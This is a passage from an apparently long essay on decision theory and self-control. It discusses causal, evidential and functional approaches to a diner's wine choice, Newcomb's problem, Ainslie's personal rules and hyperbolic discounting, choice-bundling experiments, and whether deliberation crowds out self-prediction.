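A causal theorist uses 0.10, so refusing gains 0.72 later, which doesn't make up for the loss of 1. An evidential theorist uses 0.35, for a later gain of 2.52, and a functional theorist uses 0.20, for a later gain of 1.44, so both would refuse. The records contain only the total, so the diner would need other evidence to divide it up.

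Causal theorists leave out the other links because they hold fixed whatever a choice does not influence. If the diner has already lost interest in her work, refusing one glass will not restore it. If her procedure would lead her to accept a glass next week, refusing tonight can change that only by altering her memories, habits or reasons.

Evidential theorists count all three because each is evidence of what is likely to happen if she refuses. Ahmed defends the theory in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021). *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018), his chapter in the volume edited by Bermúdez, applies it to self-control and treats addiction as a Newcomb problem.

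In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. An evidential theorist takes only the closed box, since people who do so nearly always find the million. A causal theorist takes both, since her choice cannot change what is already there. An addict can face a similar choice if indulging now gives her a small, certain pleasure but also indicates that she is unlikely ever to quit.

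Ahmed's chapter includes a proof of exactly when the two theories give different recommendations, and a model in which they agree. For the diner, the recommendations differ when the total q is above the break-even value but its causal part is below it.

The obvious objection is that the diner would be trying to produce good news about herself without changing what the news is about. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the philosopher David Lewis that evidential theory recommends "managing the news". But they do not think Newcomb's problem shows this to be a mistake, because functional decision theory also recommends taking only the closed box. Similarly, a functional theorist can tell the diner to refuse without giving any weight to what her refusal would reveal about her character.

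An evidential theorist can try to answer with the "tickle" defence. Suppose a strong craving links tonight's drinking to later drinking, and the diner notices the craving before she chooses. The craving has already given her the bad news, so drinking adds nothing to it. The part of q that came from the craving disappears, and evidential theory moves closer to causal theory. Some philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue that this defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it works for some processes of deliberation, which he calls a modest proposal. In the diner's case, the defence depends on whether she can notice the trait by introspection. She may notice a craving this way but learn about a slow loss of interest only from her own behaviour.

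Functional theorists have the opposite difficulty, because they need to decide which of the diner's traits belong to her decision procedure and which merely affect it. Her fondness for wine counts towards q only if it is part of the procedure. A person has no equivalent of the source code that can help settle such questions for a computer program. The answer can change the advice. If the shared procedure contributed only 0.03 in the example above, a functional theorist would use a q of 0.13 and tell the diner to drink.

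### "Just this once"

The diner can object that the argument leaves out the best series of choices. If she drinks tonight and refuses at the nine later dinners, she gets the extra 1 tonight as well as the full 7.2 later, whereas ten refusals would give her only the 7.2.

Thoma raises a similar problem for philosophers who defend self-control by judging strategies instead of single acts. As Bermúdez summarises her argument, temptation returns when a person compares strategies, because she will typically prefer one that allows selective exceptions. The diner, for example, prefers the strategy "one glass, except tonight" to "one glass".

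The diner can't choose that whole series tonight, however. She can choose only whether to drink at this dinner. If she drinks, and her probability of refusing at each of the nine later dinners is then 0.4, drinking is worth 1 + 9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.88. If she refuses, and that probability is then 0.6, refusing is worth 9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.32. So she should refuse, although the series she had in mind would be better than either.

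The same reply rules out the strongest form of the repetition argument, in which she chooses all ten refusals at once. DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that a person at a given time decides only what to do at that time. If her choices at different times combine badly, neither her earlier nor her later self could fully control the result. The break-even condition is compatible with this, because it concerns only what accompanies a single act.

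*TDT for Humans* similarly weakens its advice. It first tells readers to make each decision as if they would immediately receive the long-term rewards of making it repeatedly, which amounts to setting q at 1. It then notes that people differ from idealised agents, and suggests counting only ten per cent of the value of the whole series. With a q of 0.1, the diner would need 13 later dinners, instead of nine, before refusing was worthwhile. A reader of the essay adds that deciding something today makes the same decision more likely in similar cases, but does not guarantee it.

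A promise to indulge one last time is especially suspect. *On Defecting On Yourself*, another online essay, takes an example from Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*. A sober alcoholic thinks the best future is a final binge today and sobriety from tomorrow. But he will be much the same person tomorrow, and if he drinks today, he has less reason to believe he will stop. If he drinks early in the new year, just after the best opportunity for a fresh start, he has even less reason to expect to stay sober on an ordinary day.

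The essay concludes that only two patterns are stable, always abstaining and always drinking. That goes too far for people in general. If one indulgence barely changes what someone will do later, q is small, and she can indulge occasionally without giving up much.

The same essay describes a person who fears poisoned food and wants to test just one more meal before he stops worrying. Each test is a small burden, but he would prefer a life without testing to one of constant testing. So the repetition argument can also count against caution that looks sensible on each occasion.

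Some exceptions are genuine. Suppose the diner wants a second glass because it is her daughter's wedding. She should ask how many later evenings would give her an equally good excuse. If only one would, then even with a q of 1 she would gain only 0.8 later by refusing, so she should drink. If her excuse is that she has had a hard week, it will probably apply at most later dinners too. Her procedure tonight is then closer to "drink when the week has been hard" than to "drink just this once".

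### The last occasion

At the last dinner in a series, n is zero, so the left side of the break-even condition is also zero and the argument gives the diner no reason to refuse.

This can undermine the earlier refusals too. Suppose she knows that the tenth dinner is the last, and she decides at every dinner by the break-even condition alone. She will drink at the tenth dinner whatever she does at the ninth, so q is zero at the ninth and she will drink then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier dinner, back to the first.

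The regress fails if nine refusals would leave her with a habit strong enough to make her refuse at the tenth dinner. It also has no starting point if she doesn't know which dinner will be the last, which is usually the case in life and is built into Ainslie's game.

But some last occasions are easy to recognise. Ainslie imagines a mediocre film actor who must look terrified just before a toboggan run. He can't fake the fear, so he signs up to do the run himself, although the director would happily use a stuntman. Once he has played the scene, he can back out. Audience members occasionally point out to Ainslie that if the scene needed a second take, an actor who had backed out once would find it hard to believe that he would go through with the run next time. Ainslie calls this a partial solution and asks what the actor should do if he knows there will be no second take.

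Someone who thinks the actor should still do the run, or the diner should still refuse, needs an argument that does not depend on later choices. One option is to judge acts from an earlier time. Greene (*Rationality and Success*, 2013) observes that causal and evidential theorists both tell an agent to do what is best at the time of decision. Under his alternative, "inceptive maximization", an agent follows the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning. Before the first dinner, the diner ranked one glass above two for every evening, including the last, so this approach would favour refusing. Greene supports it mainly by showing that agents who do what is best at the time of decision fare badly when others can reliably predict them. Nobody has to predict the diner's last choice, so this argument has less force in her case.

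Bratman defends following through without asking the diner to judge from the past. He accepts that a person's present ranking of her options normally overrides an earlier policy, and that sticking to the policy regardless would be "policy worship". But he thinks temptation can be an exception. He argues that the diner's one-glass policy has a better claim to represent where she stands than her preference for a second glass, because the policy organises her thinking and conduct over time, while the preference concerns only tonight.

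Bratman also appeals to regret. The diner knows that she will be sorry if she drinks and glad if she refuses, and someone who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later. He thinks her present ranking can therefore lose its usual authority. Both arguments apply even at the last dinner, because if she drinks she will still lose an evening's work and regret it. They are defences of resolute choice, and they work even when q is zero.

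### Cases that only look similar

The repetition argument also depends on how many later choices resemble the present one. *TDT for Humans* points out, in reply to a reader, that someone on a diet consciously decides what to eat only a small fraction of the time. A meal she deliberates about therefore already differs from most of the others. If the diner will stop to think at only three of the nine later dinners, and tonight's choice has no bearing on the other six, then n is 3 and q must exceed about 0.42.

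She may also be in a different state. The same author compares a person to a loose group of "spirits", each concerned with a need such as hunger, friendship or curiosity, with only one or two in charge at a time. He describes watching a season of *Game of Thrones* on a long flight and staying in a cruel mood for a day afterwards. A decision he had made in a better mood might have had little to do with how he acted that day. He suggests making the same choice about ten times before relying on it, because by then a person will have made it in many moods.

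He also objects that each act changes the person who does it, so the next choice comes from a slightly different procedure. This is a problem for the link through a shared procedure, but it supports the causal link. If refusing wine makes the diner more comfortable refusing it later, even a causal theorist will count that as a reason to refuse.

Believing in a strong link can also do harm. One reader of the essay warns that people who treat every act as a sign of who they are may find decisions agonising, and may take one missed gym session as proof that they will never go. Suppose this belief leaves the diner's chance of later refusals at 60 per cent if she refuses tonight, but lowers it from 40 to 10 per cent if she drinks. Her q rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which strengthens the case for refusing tonight. But q rises only because she is less likely to refuse later if she drinks tonight, and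 in that case her expected gain from later refusals falls from 2.88 to 0.72.

The diner can also choose which cases count as similar to suit herself. She can always find something special about tonight, such as a better wine or an easier day tomorrow. *TDT for Humans* recommends stating the boundaries clearly in advance but expresses doubt that this can solve the problem. Life has too many details for anyone to list the ones that matter, and people learn to notice differences they once overlooked.

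## Personal rules and willpower

The diner changes her mind when someone offers her a second glass, although she has learned nothing new about wine or work. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie traces such reversals to the way people value delayed rewards. He thinks this way of valuing rewards can also give people a reason to resist temptation.

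### Why preferences reverse as a reward comes near

People and other animals usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this delay discounting. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the standard formula for its hyperbolic form:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, k measures the person's impatience, and V is what the reward is worth to her now.

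Suppose k is 1 per day, and she can have 30 now or 100 in three days. The 30 is worth 30 to her, while the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 3) = 25, so she takes the 30. Ten days earlier, the 30 was worth 30/11, or about 2.7, and the 100 was worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she preferred to wait. Her preference reverses about seven hours before the smaller reward becomes available.

The preference reverses because three extra days matter less when both rewards are far away. Waiting 3 days instead of none divides the value of a reward by 4, but waiting 13 days instead of 10 divides it by only about 1.3.

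Under exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. A reward of size A after a delay of D days has the value V = Aδ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone must choose between a reward of 30 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later. If the three-day wait reduces the value of the 100 to 25, she prefers the 30. She prefers it however far away both rewards are, because any further delay reduces their values by the same proportion. A more patient person, who values the delayed 100 at more than 30, would always prefer the larger reward. Neither would change her mind just because time had passed.

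In Schuhr's doctoral thesis in economics, *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, students chose between a sum of money and a larger sum 28 days later, with real payments. Some could get the smaller sum the same day, and others only after 35 days. The second group was 11 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose the larger sum, depending on the amount, although the difference for the smallest amount, $10, could have been due to chance. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern, but different students made the near and distant choices, so Schuhr did not observe anyone changing their mind.

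Some economists doubt that the hyperbolic formula describes most people. In *The Economics of Addiction*, Hofmeyr (2015) challenges the common assumption that it fits best. He criticises studies that use imaginary payments or assume that people value twice as much money twice as highly, but he confirms that smokers tend to discount the future more steeply than non-smokers. Schuhr estimated that, in a student sample, exponential discounting accounted for about 45 per cent of choices and hyperbolic discounting for the rest.

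Ainslie answers that people are born with steep discount curves and that some later learn to choose as if they discounted exponentially. Experiments with animals and young children support the claim about inborn curves. The claim about learning makes his theory harder to test on adults, because the theory can then fit either pattern of choice.

### Adding up a series of choices

Bundling means evaluating a series of similar choices together instead of one at a time. *A brief review of choice bundling* gives the example of replacing the question "should I smoke today?" with "should I smoke this month?"

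Suppose the choice between 30 now and 100 in three days comes up every ten days, and the person has to choose either all the small rewards or all the large ones. The table gives the total value of each series to her at the first choice. The exponential columns use a discount rate that makes the first choice equally tempting.

| Choices in the bundle | Small rewards, hyperbolic | Large rewards, hyperbolic | Small rewards, exponential | Large rewards, exponential |
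|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 30.3 | 25.2 |

With hyperbolic discounting, she prefers the small rewards if the bundle contains one or two choices, but the large ones if it contains three. In the first choice, the small reward is worth 5 more to her than the large one. In the second and third, which are further off, the large reward is worth about 4.4 and 2.7 more, and together these outweigh the 5.

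With exponential discounting, the ratio of the small reward's value to the large one's stays at 30 to 25 in every later pair, so adding more pairs never changes the result.

Bundling can help only someone who prefers the larger reward when both are far away. That includes some people who discount in a third way, quasi-hyperbolically. In this formula, which many economists use, any delay removes a fixed fraction of a reward's value, in addition to ordinary exponential discounting. Suppose a person values any delayed reward at a quarter of its amount, however long the delay. She prefers 30 now to 100 in three days, because the 100 is worth 25 to her. But if she bundles two such choices, the small rewards are worth 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 and the large ones 50, so she switches to the large rewards with even fewer choices bundled than the hyperbolic discounter needs.

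Ainslie accepts that this can happen, but points out that it requires someone who is already patient about everything except immediate rewards, and he wants to explain how people become patient in the first place. Whether or not he is right, an experiment in which bundling makes people more patient is better evidence against exponential discounting than against quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

A more serious problem with using this arithmetic to explain willpower is that in ordinary life nobody forces the person to choose the whole series at once. She could take the 30 today and plan to wait on the next two occasions, which would be worth about 41.3 to her now, more than either series in the table. This is the same reasoning as the diner's "just this once". Bundling can't help her unless something makes the later rewards depend on what she does today.

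### Each choice as a test case

In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009), Ainslie argues that her own prediction can make the connection. His account has four steps:

1. When temptation comes, she treats her present choice as a test case for how she will choose on similar occasions.
2. If she gives in, she lowers her forecast of her later restraint.
3. She now expects to lose the later rewards anyway, so she has less to gain by holding out.
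4. She is therefore more likely to give in next time, which lowers her forecast again.

Holding out raises her forecast that she will hold out in future, so she has more to lose by giving in next time. A personal rule is a policy of treating one's choices this way. Ainslie's example is a dieter deciding whether to eat a piece of chocolate. One piece will not make her noticeably heavier, but eating it may make her stop expecting to stick to her diet.

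Ainslie compares the relationship between a person's present and later selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, though each is tempted to cheat. Players often cooperate because they fear retaliation. A later self has no wish to punish an earlier one, but may give up if restraint no longer seems likely to achieve anything. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink damages her belief that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason not to get drunk.

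The forecast can make a large difference. In the example with three choices, giving in today gains her 5, and restraint on both later occasions is worth about 7.15 to her now. Suppose she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of holding out on each later occasion if she holds out today, and a 10 per cent chance if she gives in. By the break-even condition for repeated choices, holding out today gains her 0.8 × 7.15, or about 5.7. This is more than the 5 she would gain by giving in, so she should wait for the larger reward.

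Suppose a bad week makes her less sure of herself, and she lowers the 90 per cent to 75. Holding out now brings her only 0.65 × 7.15, or about 4.6, so she takes the smaller reward, even though the rewards and her impatience haven't changed. Giving in is then a reason to lower her forecast further next time. Two people with identical tastes could therefore settle into opposite habits, one always waiting and the other always giving in, and both would find their forecasts confirmed.

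A longer series makes restraint easier to sustain. With nine later choices instead of two, later restraint is worth about 15.5 in total, so she should hold out if doing so raises the probability of later restraint by a third.

Ainslie concludes that nobody can reliably predict such choices from a person's incentives alone. He suspects that economists have avoided such models because they want each set of incentives to lead to a single predicted choice. This is reasonable, because a theory that allows both restraint and indulgence is hard to refute without a way to measure the person's forecast of their own behavior.

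Someone with a personal rule holds out against temptation because, given what she expects to follow, holding out looks better to her now. Her behaviour resembles that of a resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan because she adopted it. But her reasoning is a form of sophisticated choice in which her present act changes her prediction of what she will do later, so even a causal decision theorist can accept it. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, by contrast, modelled sophisticated people who take their later preference reversals as fixed and can only avoid tempting situations.

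### Other explanations of willpower

According to Ainslie, philosophers such as Bratman and McClennen explain willpower as a refusal to reconsider one's plans. He objects that people sometimes reconsider a plan while tempted and still keep to it. A personal rule can explain this because the person can weigh everything again and find that the later rewards still outweigh the present one.

The psychologists Mark Muraven and Roy Baumeister compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use. In their experiments, people who had worked on an unpleasant task showed less self-control in a later, unrelated one. But Muraven later found that merely expecting an unpleasant task has the same effect, which literal exhaustion can't explain. Replications have since suggested that the original effect is small or doesn't exist. To the extent that the effect is real, Ainslie thinks it occurs because people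 keep track of their own good behavior and ask less of themselves when they have been good or expect to be.

People can also resist a temptation by not thinking about it. This does not require predicting one's own behavior, so not every success at self-control is evidence for personal rules. Ainslie considers this method too unstable to rely on for long, since a person may start thinking about the temptation again at any time.

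### Bright lines, exceptions and rigid rules

A personal rule fails if the person excuses lapses as exceptions. Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve would not affect her sobriety for the rest of the year, but she could reason the same way about her birthday, a friend's birthday, or Saturdays. In his view, temptation depends less on how near a reward is than on whether the person can find a reason to treat the occasion as an exception.

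People can defend a personal rule more easily if it draws a bright line, one that leaves little room for argument, such as the line between some drinking and none. Nobody can give up eating or spending money altogether, so a dieter or spendthrift has to choose a limit, and no limit stands out from the others. Ainslie cites research in which most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters lose weight in the long term.

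These figures fit his account but are weak evidence for it. They come from separate studies of different people, and losing weight is also hard for reasons unrelated to where one draws a line, such as hunger.

Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members to admit that they are helpless against alcohol. Ainslie explains how this admission can strengthen a member's will. If she believes that any exception will lead to loss of control, her whole sobriety is at stake each time she is tempted, so she doesn't try to work out how many exceptions she can safely make.

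But a single drink can then convince her that she has nothing left to protect. Ainslie observes that a lapse does the most harm to the most influential self-predictions.

A strict rule can also prevent sensible exceptions, because it blocks excuses only by excluding some good reasons too. Suppose someone saving for a house has a rule against spending her savings, and her car needs an urgent repair. If she can't distinguish this good reason from her past excuses, she may refuse to pay for the repair and lose her job because she can't get to work.

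### Learning about one's own willpower

Someone who knows what she wants may still need to watch her own behaviour to find out what she will do. In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed that this is because people remember their actions better than they remember how strong the temptation was.

In their model, a person doesn't know exactly how much willpower she has. She first decides whether to attempt something demanding, such as giving up alcohol. If she does, she later faces a craving, knows how strong it is, and either resists it or gives in. By the time she considers another attempt, she may no longer remember how strong the craving was, but she remembers what she did and uses this to judge her willpower.

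Suppose strong-willed people persist 90 per cent of the time and weak-willed people 30 per cent, and a woman thinks she is equally likely to be either. If she persists, the probability that she is strong-willed rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If she gives up, it falls to 12.5 per cent, because 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. The probability that she will persist at the next attempt is then 75 per cent if she persisted this time and 37.5 per cent if she gave up.

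If another attempt is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds 60 per cent, as it was for the professor's review, giving up once will stop her from trying again. She may therefore persist today, despite a strong craving, to preserve the confidence she will need later. Even a weak-willed person has this reason to persist, so if she knows she sometimes acts on it, her record becomes weaker evidence that she is strong-willed.

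The model also avoids the "tickle" defence, on which a person learns nothing new from an act if she has already noticed the craving behind it. Even if she learns nothing new at the time, the act will be informative months later, when she has forgotten the craving.

Outside help can have a hidden drawback in this model. If her husband locks away the wine, she stays sober but doesn't learn whether she could have done so alone. When he is away, she may trust her restraint less than if she had faced some temptation and resisted it.

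Bénabou and Tirole also explain why rules become too rigid. A lapse damages a person's confidence less if she remembers a good excuse for it, such as illness. But if she knows that she tends to remember her excuses as better than they were, she may decide not to trust them at all. She might then keep to the rule even when breaking it would be better for her, because she would later see the exception as a sign of weakness. They apply this to compulsive behaviour such as miserliness and overwork.

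Ainslie considers Bénabou and Tirole's model close to his own earlier account, except that it assumes quasi-hyperbolic discounting and explains differently why people need to predict themselves. In their model, a person has a certain amount of willpower and her behaviour helps her find out how much, though a lapse may mislead her about her ability. In Ainslie's account, her forecast can confirm itself even if there is no such amount to discover, so a lapse can make her pessimism true.

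### Experiments that impose a bundle

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello ran the best-known experiment on bundling in 2001. They first held an auction to find the smallest immediate sum of money that each student would prefer to a larger, later one. They then offered that choice five times, a week apart. Some students chose each week, while others made one choice at the start for all five weeks. According to Ainslie, a much larger proportion of students chose the larger, later rewards when choosing for all five weeks at once. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

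Ainslie and John Monterosso ran a similar experiment on rats in 2003, with sugar water as the reward. They set the amounts so that each rat was close to indifferent between a smaller, sooner drink and a larger, later one. The rats chose the larger drink more often when a single choice covered the next three trials. Ainslie argues that since rats have no cultural ideas about prudence, the increase in patience must come from how animals discount rewards.

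This is good evidence that animals add up the values of delayed rewards, but a rat in this experiment doesn't need willpower, because once it has chosen, it can't switch to the smaller drink on the next trial. A student who chooses five weeks of pizza at once can't switch later either. An imposed bundle is a kind of precommitment, because it removes the later temptations that a personal rule is supposed to help people resist.

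The early experiments with people also left open another explanation, because five payments add up to more money than one, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden therefore kept the total constant. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 sooner and $1,000 later, paid in a single sum or in three or nine instalments. They excluded 30 people from the main analysis for failing checks on their answers.

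They measured how long the larger amount had to be delayed before the two options seemed equally good. The average was 266 days for a single payment, 443 days for each payment in a series of three, and 715 days for each payment in a series of nine. For someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment, the hyperbolic formula predicts about 410 days for the series of three and 650 days for the series of nine, which is fairly close to the observed averages. But individuals varied a lot, and Stein and Madden could not establish that the predicted and observed effects were equivalent.

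A later experiment tested smokers, for whom many of the important consequences are losses, such as illness. BiotechHunter's *Effects of Choice Bundling on Valuation of Delayed Gains and Losses* lists 308 participants and compares one payment with three that add up to the same amount. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that bundling made smokers give more weight to delayed gains and had a larger effect on delayed losses. This is encouraging for using bundling to help people quit, but the experiment measured choices about money, not whether anyone smoked less.

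In 2013, Schuhr ran an experiment with real payments on 266 students. In some sessions they made isolated choices between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one. In others they saw two or three such choices side by side, with payment dates 35 days apart. Seeing a series made students 4 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose the larger, later sum, and the effect was largest when the stakes were highest. For the first choice in the series, the increase was 5 to 17 points.

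Some of these students could choose differently for each date, while others had to make the same choice for every date. This requirement should have made the second group more patient, but one of Schuhr's analyses suggested the opposite. Schuhr treats a choice that fits exponential discounting as a sign of successful self-control. Seeing a series of choices raised the estimated probability of such a choice by 31 percentage points, while requiring the choices to match lowered it by 33.

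Schuhr takes this result as further evidence that people bundle choices on their own when they see them together. But the result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of bundling, because adding up the rewards should matter most when the choices have to match. Each version of the experiment also ran in a single session with different students, so differences between the groups may have affected the results.

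Even the students who were free to choose differently made all their choices in one sitting. They decided in the laboratory, in August or September, about payments in October or November, so they never had to resist a new temptation when the time came. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people evaluate a series than of whether they can keep to a rule.

### Experiments that only suggest a bundle

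An experiment can test Ainslie's mechanism only if it leaves people free to change their minds later. Kirby and Guastello had a third group choose afresh each week, like the first group, but told them that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". Ainslie reports that these students chose the larger, later reward more often than those who received no suggestion, but less often than those who chose for all five weeks at once. Stein and Madden add that the suggestion's effect was statistically significant for pizza but not for money.

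André Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the money experiment with students, half of whom were smokers. They asked each student for the smallest sum in one day that the student would prefer to a fixed, larger sum in ten days. They told the students they would offer this choice four to six times, two weeks apart, and offered it four times. Ainslie reports that the smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series at once, and also when the experimenters only suggested that the first choice indicated how they would choose later.

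*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers both of these experiments and reports that imposing a bundle reduced discounting more than suggesting one. Of the four bundling experiments it counts, three found that bundling made people more patient. The evidence that a suggestion is enough therefore comes from very few experiments, and the result for students choosing money was inconclusive.

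Schuhr also objects that the wording of the suggestion presents as fact something that nobody had established and that is probably false. Economists avoid misleading participants, so he left the suggestion out of his own experiment, though he does not accuse Kirby and Guastello of misleading theirs deliberately. Students may also have taken the suggestion as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, and become more patient without changing their forecasts of their own behaviour.

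Thinking about later choices can even weaken restraint. Someone who sees today's breakfast as the first of several may choose a tastier, less healthy option because she expects to eat better tomorrow. Kirby and Guastello told students that their later choices would match the first, which discouraged this excuse.

This matters for treatment because a doctor can rarely impose a bundle. As Stein and Madden point out, nobody can control when a patient will experience the health benefits of diet and exercise. Treatment would have to encourage patients to see their choices as a series, and the effect of such encouragement remains the least certain.

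Ainslie writes that the test-case part of his theory "does not lend itself to experimental test". He relies partly on thought experiments, including the one about the smoker and the angel, so it remains open whether a forecast is what links present and later choices. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to predict their restraint before and after each lapse. If Ainslie is right, a lapse that lowers the prediction should raise the chance of another lapse much more than one that leaves it unchanged, even when the craving and the rewards are the same.

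## Whether a person can predict a choice while making it

The professor decides today whether to accept the review, and he predicts whether he will write it next month. He might also try to predict today's decision. An editor who knew that he had accepted 10 of his last 20 invitations could reasonably put the chance that he accepts this one at 50 per cent. Several philosophers deny that the professor can reasonably do the same while he is deciding.

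The philosopher Isaac Levi gave this thesis its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing between options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she gives them no probabilities at all.

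The strong thesis seems to create a problem for calculating the professor's probability of follow-through. That calculation divided by the probability that he accepts, but according to the thesis, he doesn't have a probability for accepting while he is deciding. Rabinowicz replies that a person can have a conditional probability without having a probability for the condition. The professor can estimate how likely he is to write a review if he accepts it directly from his record, since he wrote 2 of the 10 reviews he accepted.

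Causal and evidential decision theorists have more at stake if a person can't predict a choice while making it. In the example of the energetic spells, the professor thinks the probability that he is in a spell is 0.3 overall and 0.8 if he accepts. Suppose he thinks it is 0.1 if he declines. To be consistent, he must then think the probability that he will accept is about 0.29. Levi (2007) makes this point about Newcomb's problem in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He concludes that someone who is still deciding can't hold all the probabilities such cases require, so the cases that divide the two theories are not proper decision problems.

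### Betting on one's own act

The main argument for the thesis starts from a way of measuring belief that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. If a bet pays 200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, her probability of rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, at least for small sums, so someone who thinks 10 is a fair price for a bet that pays 15 should also think 4 is a fair price for a bet on the same event that pays 6.

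Spohn argued in 1977 that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with the same prices and prizes, which can also be applied to the professor's case. With a follow-through probability of 0.2, accepting is worth 2 to him and declining is worth 6. Suppose someone offers him a bet that he will accept, at a price of 10 for a prize of 15. Winning would net him 5 and raise the value of accepting to 7, so he should buy the bet and accept. At a price of 4 for a prize of 6, winning would net him only 2. Accepting would then be worth 4, so he should not buy the bet, and he should decline.

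The ratio is two-thirds in both cases, but the professor should buy only one of the bets. His willingness to bet depends on whether the winnings are large enough to change what he does. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on one's own present act adds a reward to that act. Such a bet can show what the professor prefers, but not how likely he thinks he is to accept.

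Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument works only if the professor is certain he will accept once he has bought the first bet. If he buys it and then declines, he ends up with 6 − 10 = −4, whereas he gets 6 if he refuses the bet and declines. He should therefore buy only if he is more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure that he will accept. So the argument relies on the kind of self-prediction it is supposed to rule out.

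A defender can repair the argument by claiming only that offering the bet changes how likely the person is to accept, so his response can't be used to measure how likely he was to accept before the offer. But a bet on whether he will write the review next month would also change his behaviour, as leaving a deposit with a colleague might. Rabinowicz points out that the repaired argument would therefore rule out predicting later choices too, which few of the thesis's defenders want.

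They could imagine that the professor forgets each bet as soon as he makes it. A bet could then measure his forecast for next month without giving him a new reason to write. Forgetting would not help with today's decision, because he would have no time to forget. This preserves the distinction between present and later choices, but only by using imaginary bets. Rabinowicz concludes more simply that bets cannot measure some of the probabilities people have. James Joyce, another critic of the thesis, agrees that these probabilities are hard to measure but denies that they are incoherent.

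### Levi's argument from rational choice

Levi treats the bet and the act as a single decision. Suppose the professor can pay a price C for a bet that pays 10 if he declines the review. He then has four options, with these values:

| | Declines | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet | 16 − C | 2 − C |
| Refuses the bet | 6 | 2 |

Buying the bet and declining is the best option at any price below 10. He should therefore be willing to pay almost 10 for a prize of 10, which makes his fair betting rate 1. If his betting rate is his probability, he is certain that he will decline.

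Levi adds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain he won't do it. Accepting is then no longer an option for the professor, so he can only decline. The same would happen in every decision, so principles of rational choice would never have any options to exclude. Levi thinks they must sometimes exclude something, and he avoids the problem by denying that the professor should have probabilities for his options.

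Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to buy the bet and decline, taken together, without being willing to buy the bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate together, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Jackson and Pargetter reason the same way when they say the professor ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept.

Levi answers that someone who is really choosing the bet and the act together should be sure that he will carry out whichever combination he chooses. If he has doubts, he is not now deciding on the act, and Levi agrees that he may predict it. This fairly describes a single combined choice. But in such a choice, the high price the professor would pay shows only that he prefers to decline, so there is little reason to call that price a probability.

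Levi accepts much of this. He says his argument always assumed that probabilities are fair betting rates, and he agrees that someone could coherently have probabilities of another kind for his own options. He calls these a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no role in the decision.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), disputes other steps in the argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since she has evidence of her own mistakes. Even if she is certain, she may not yet know which option is rational, and finding out is often why she deliberates. And a diner who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white.

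### Whether the probability would have any use

The professor's calculation doesn't use the probability that he will accept. Accepting is worth 2 and declining 6, whether he thinks he is 10 or 90 per cent likely to accept. Spohn and Levi conclude that such a probability has no place in deliberation.

Joyce agrees that the professor's forecast of his own choice should not affect what he thinks of his options. Liu and Price report that Joyce thinks nobody should ever treat being likely or unlikely to do something as a reason to do it. That is slightly too strong, because someone might enjoy proving his own forecast right or wrong, but then the forecast matters only because he cares about the forecast itself.

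Joyce instead uses the probability to help explain how a decision comes about. In his model, the professor's confidence that he will decide to accept rises and falls as he weighs the reasons. When it reaches 0 or 1, he has decided. Because this confidence makes itself true, Joyce thinks the professor does not have to match it to his past record. He can go from being sure he will decline to being sure he will accept without learning anything new about his habits.

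Hájek thinks doing without these probabilities has strange results. Suppose that in the afternoon you think you are 50 per cent likely to order red wine with dinner. On the strong thesis, this probability has to vanish when you start deliberating at seven, and a new one has to appear once you have decided. Yet while deliberating you can surely judge that you are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Or suppose you are choosing between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. It seems natural to think you are now more likely to go there, even though you haven't decided.

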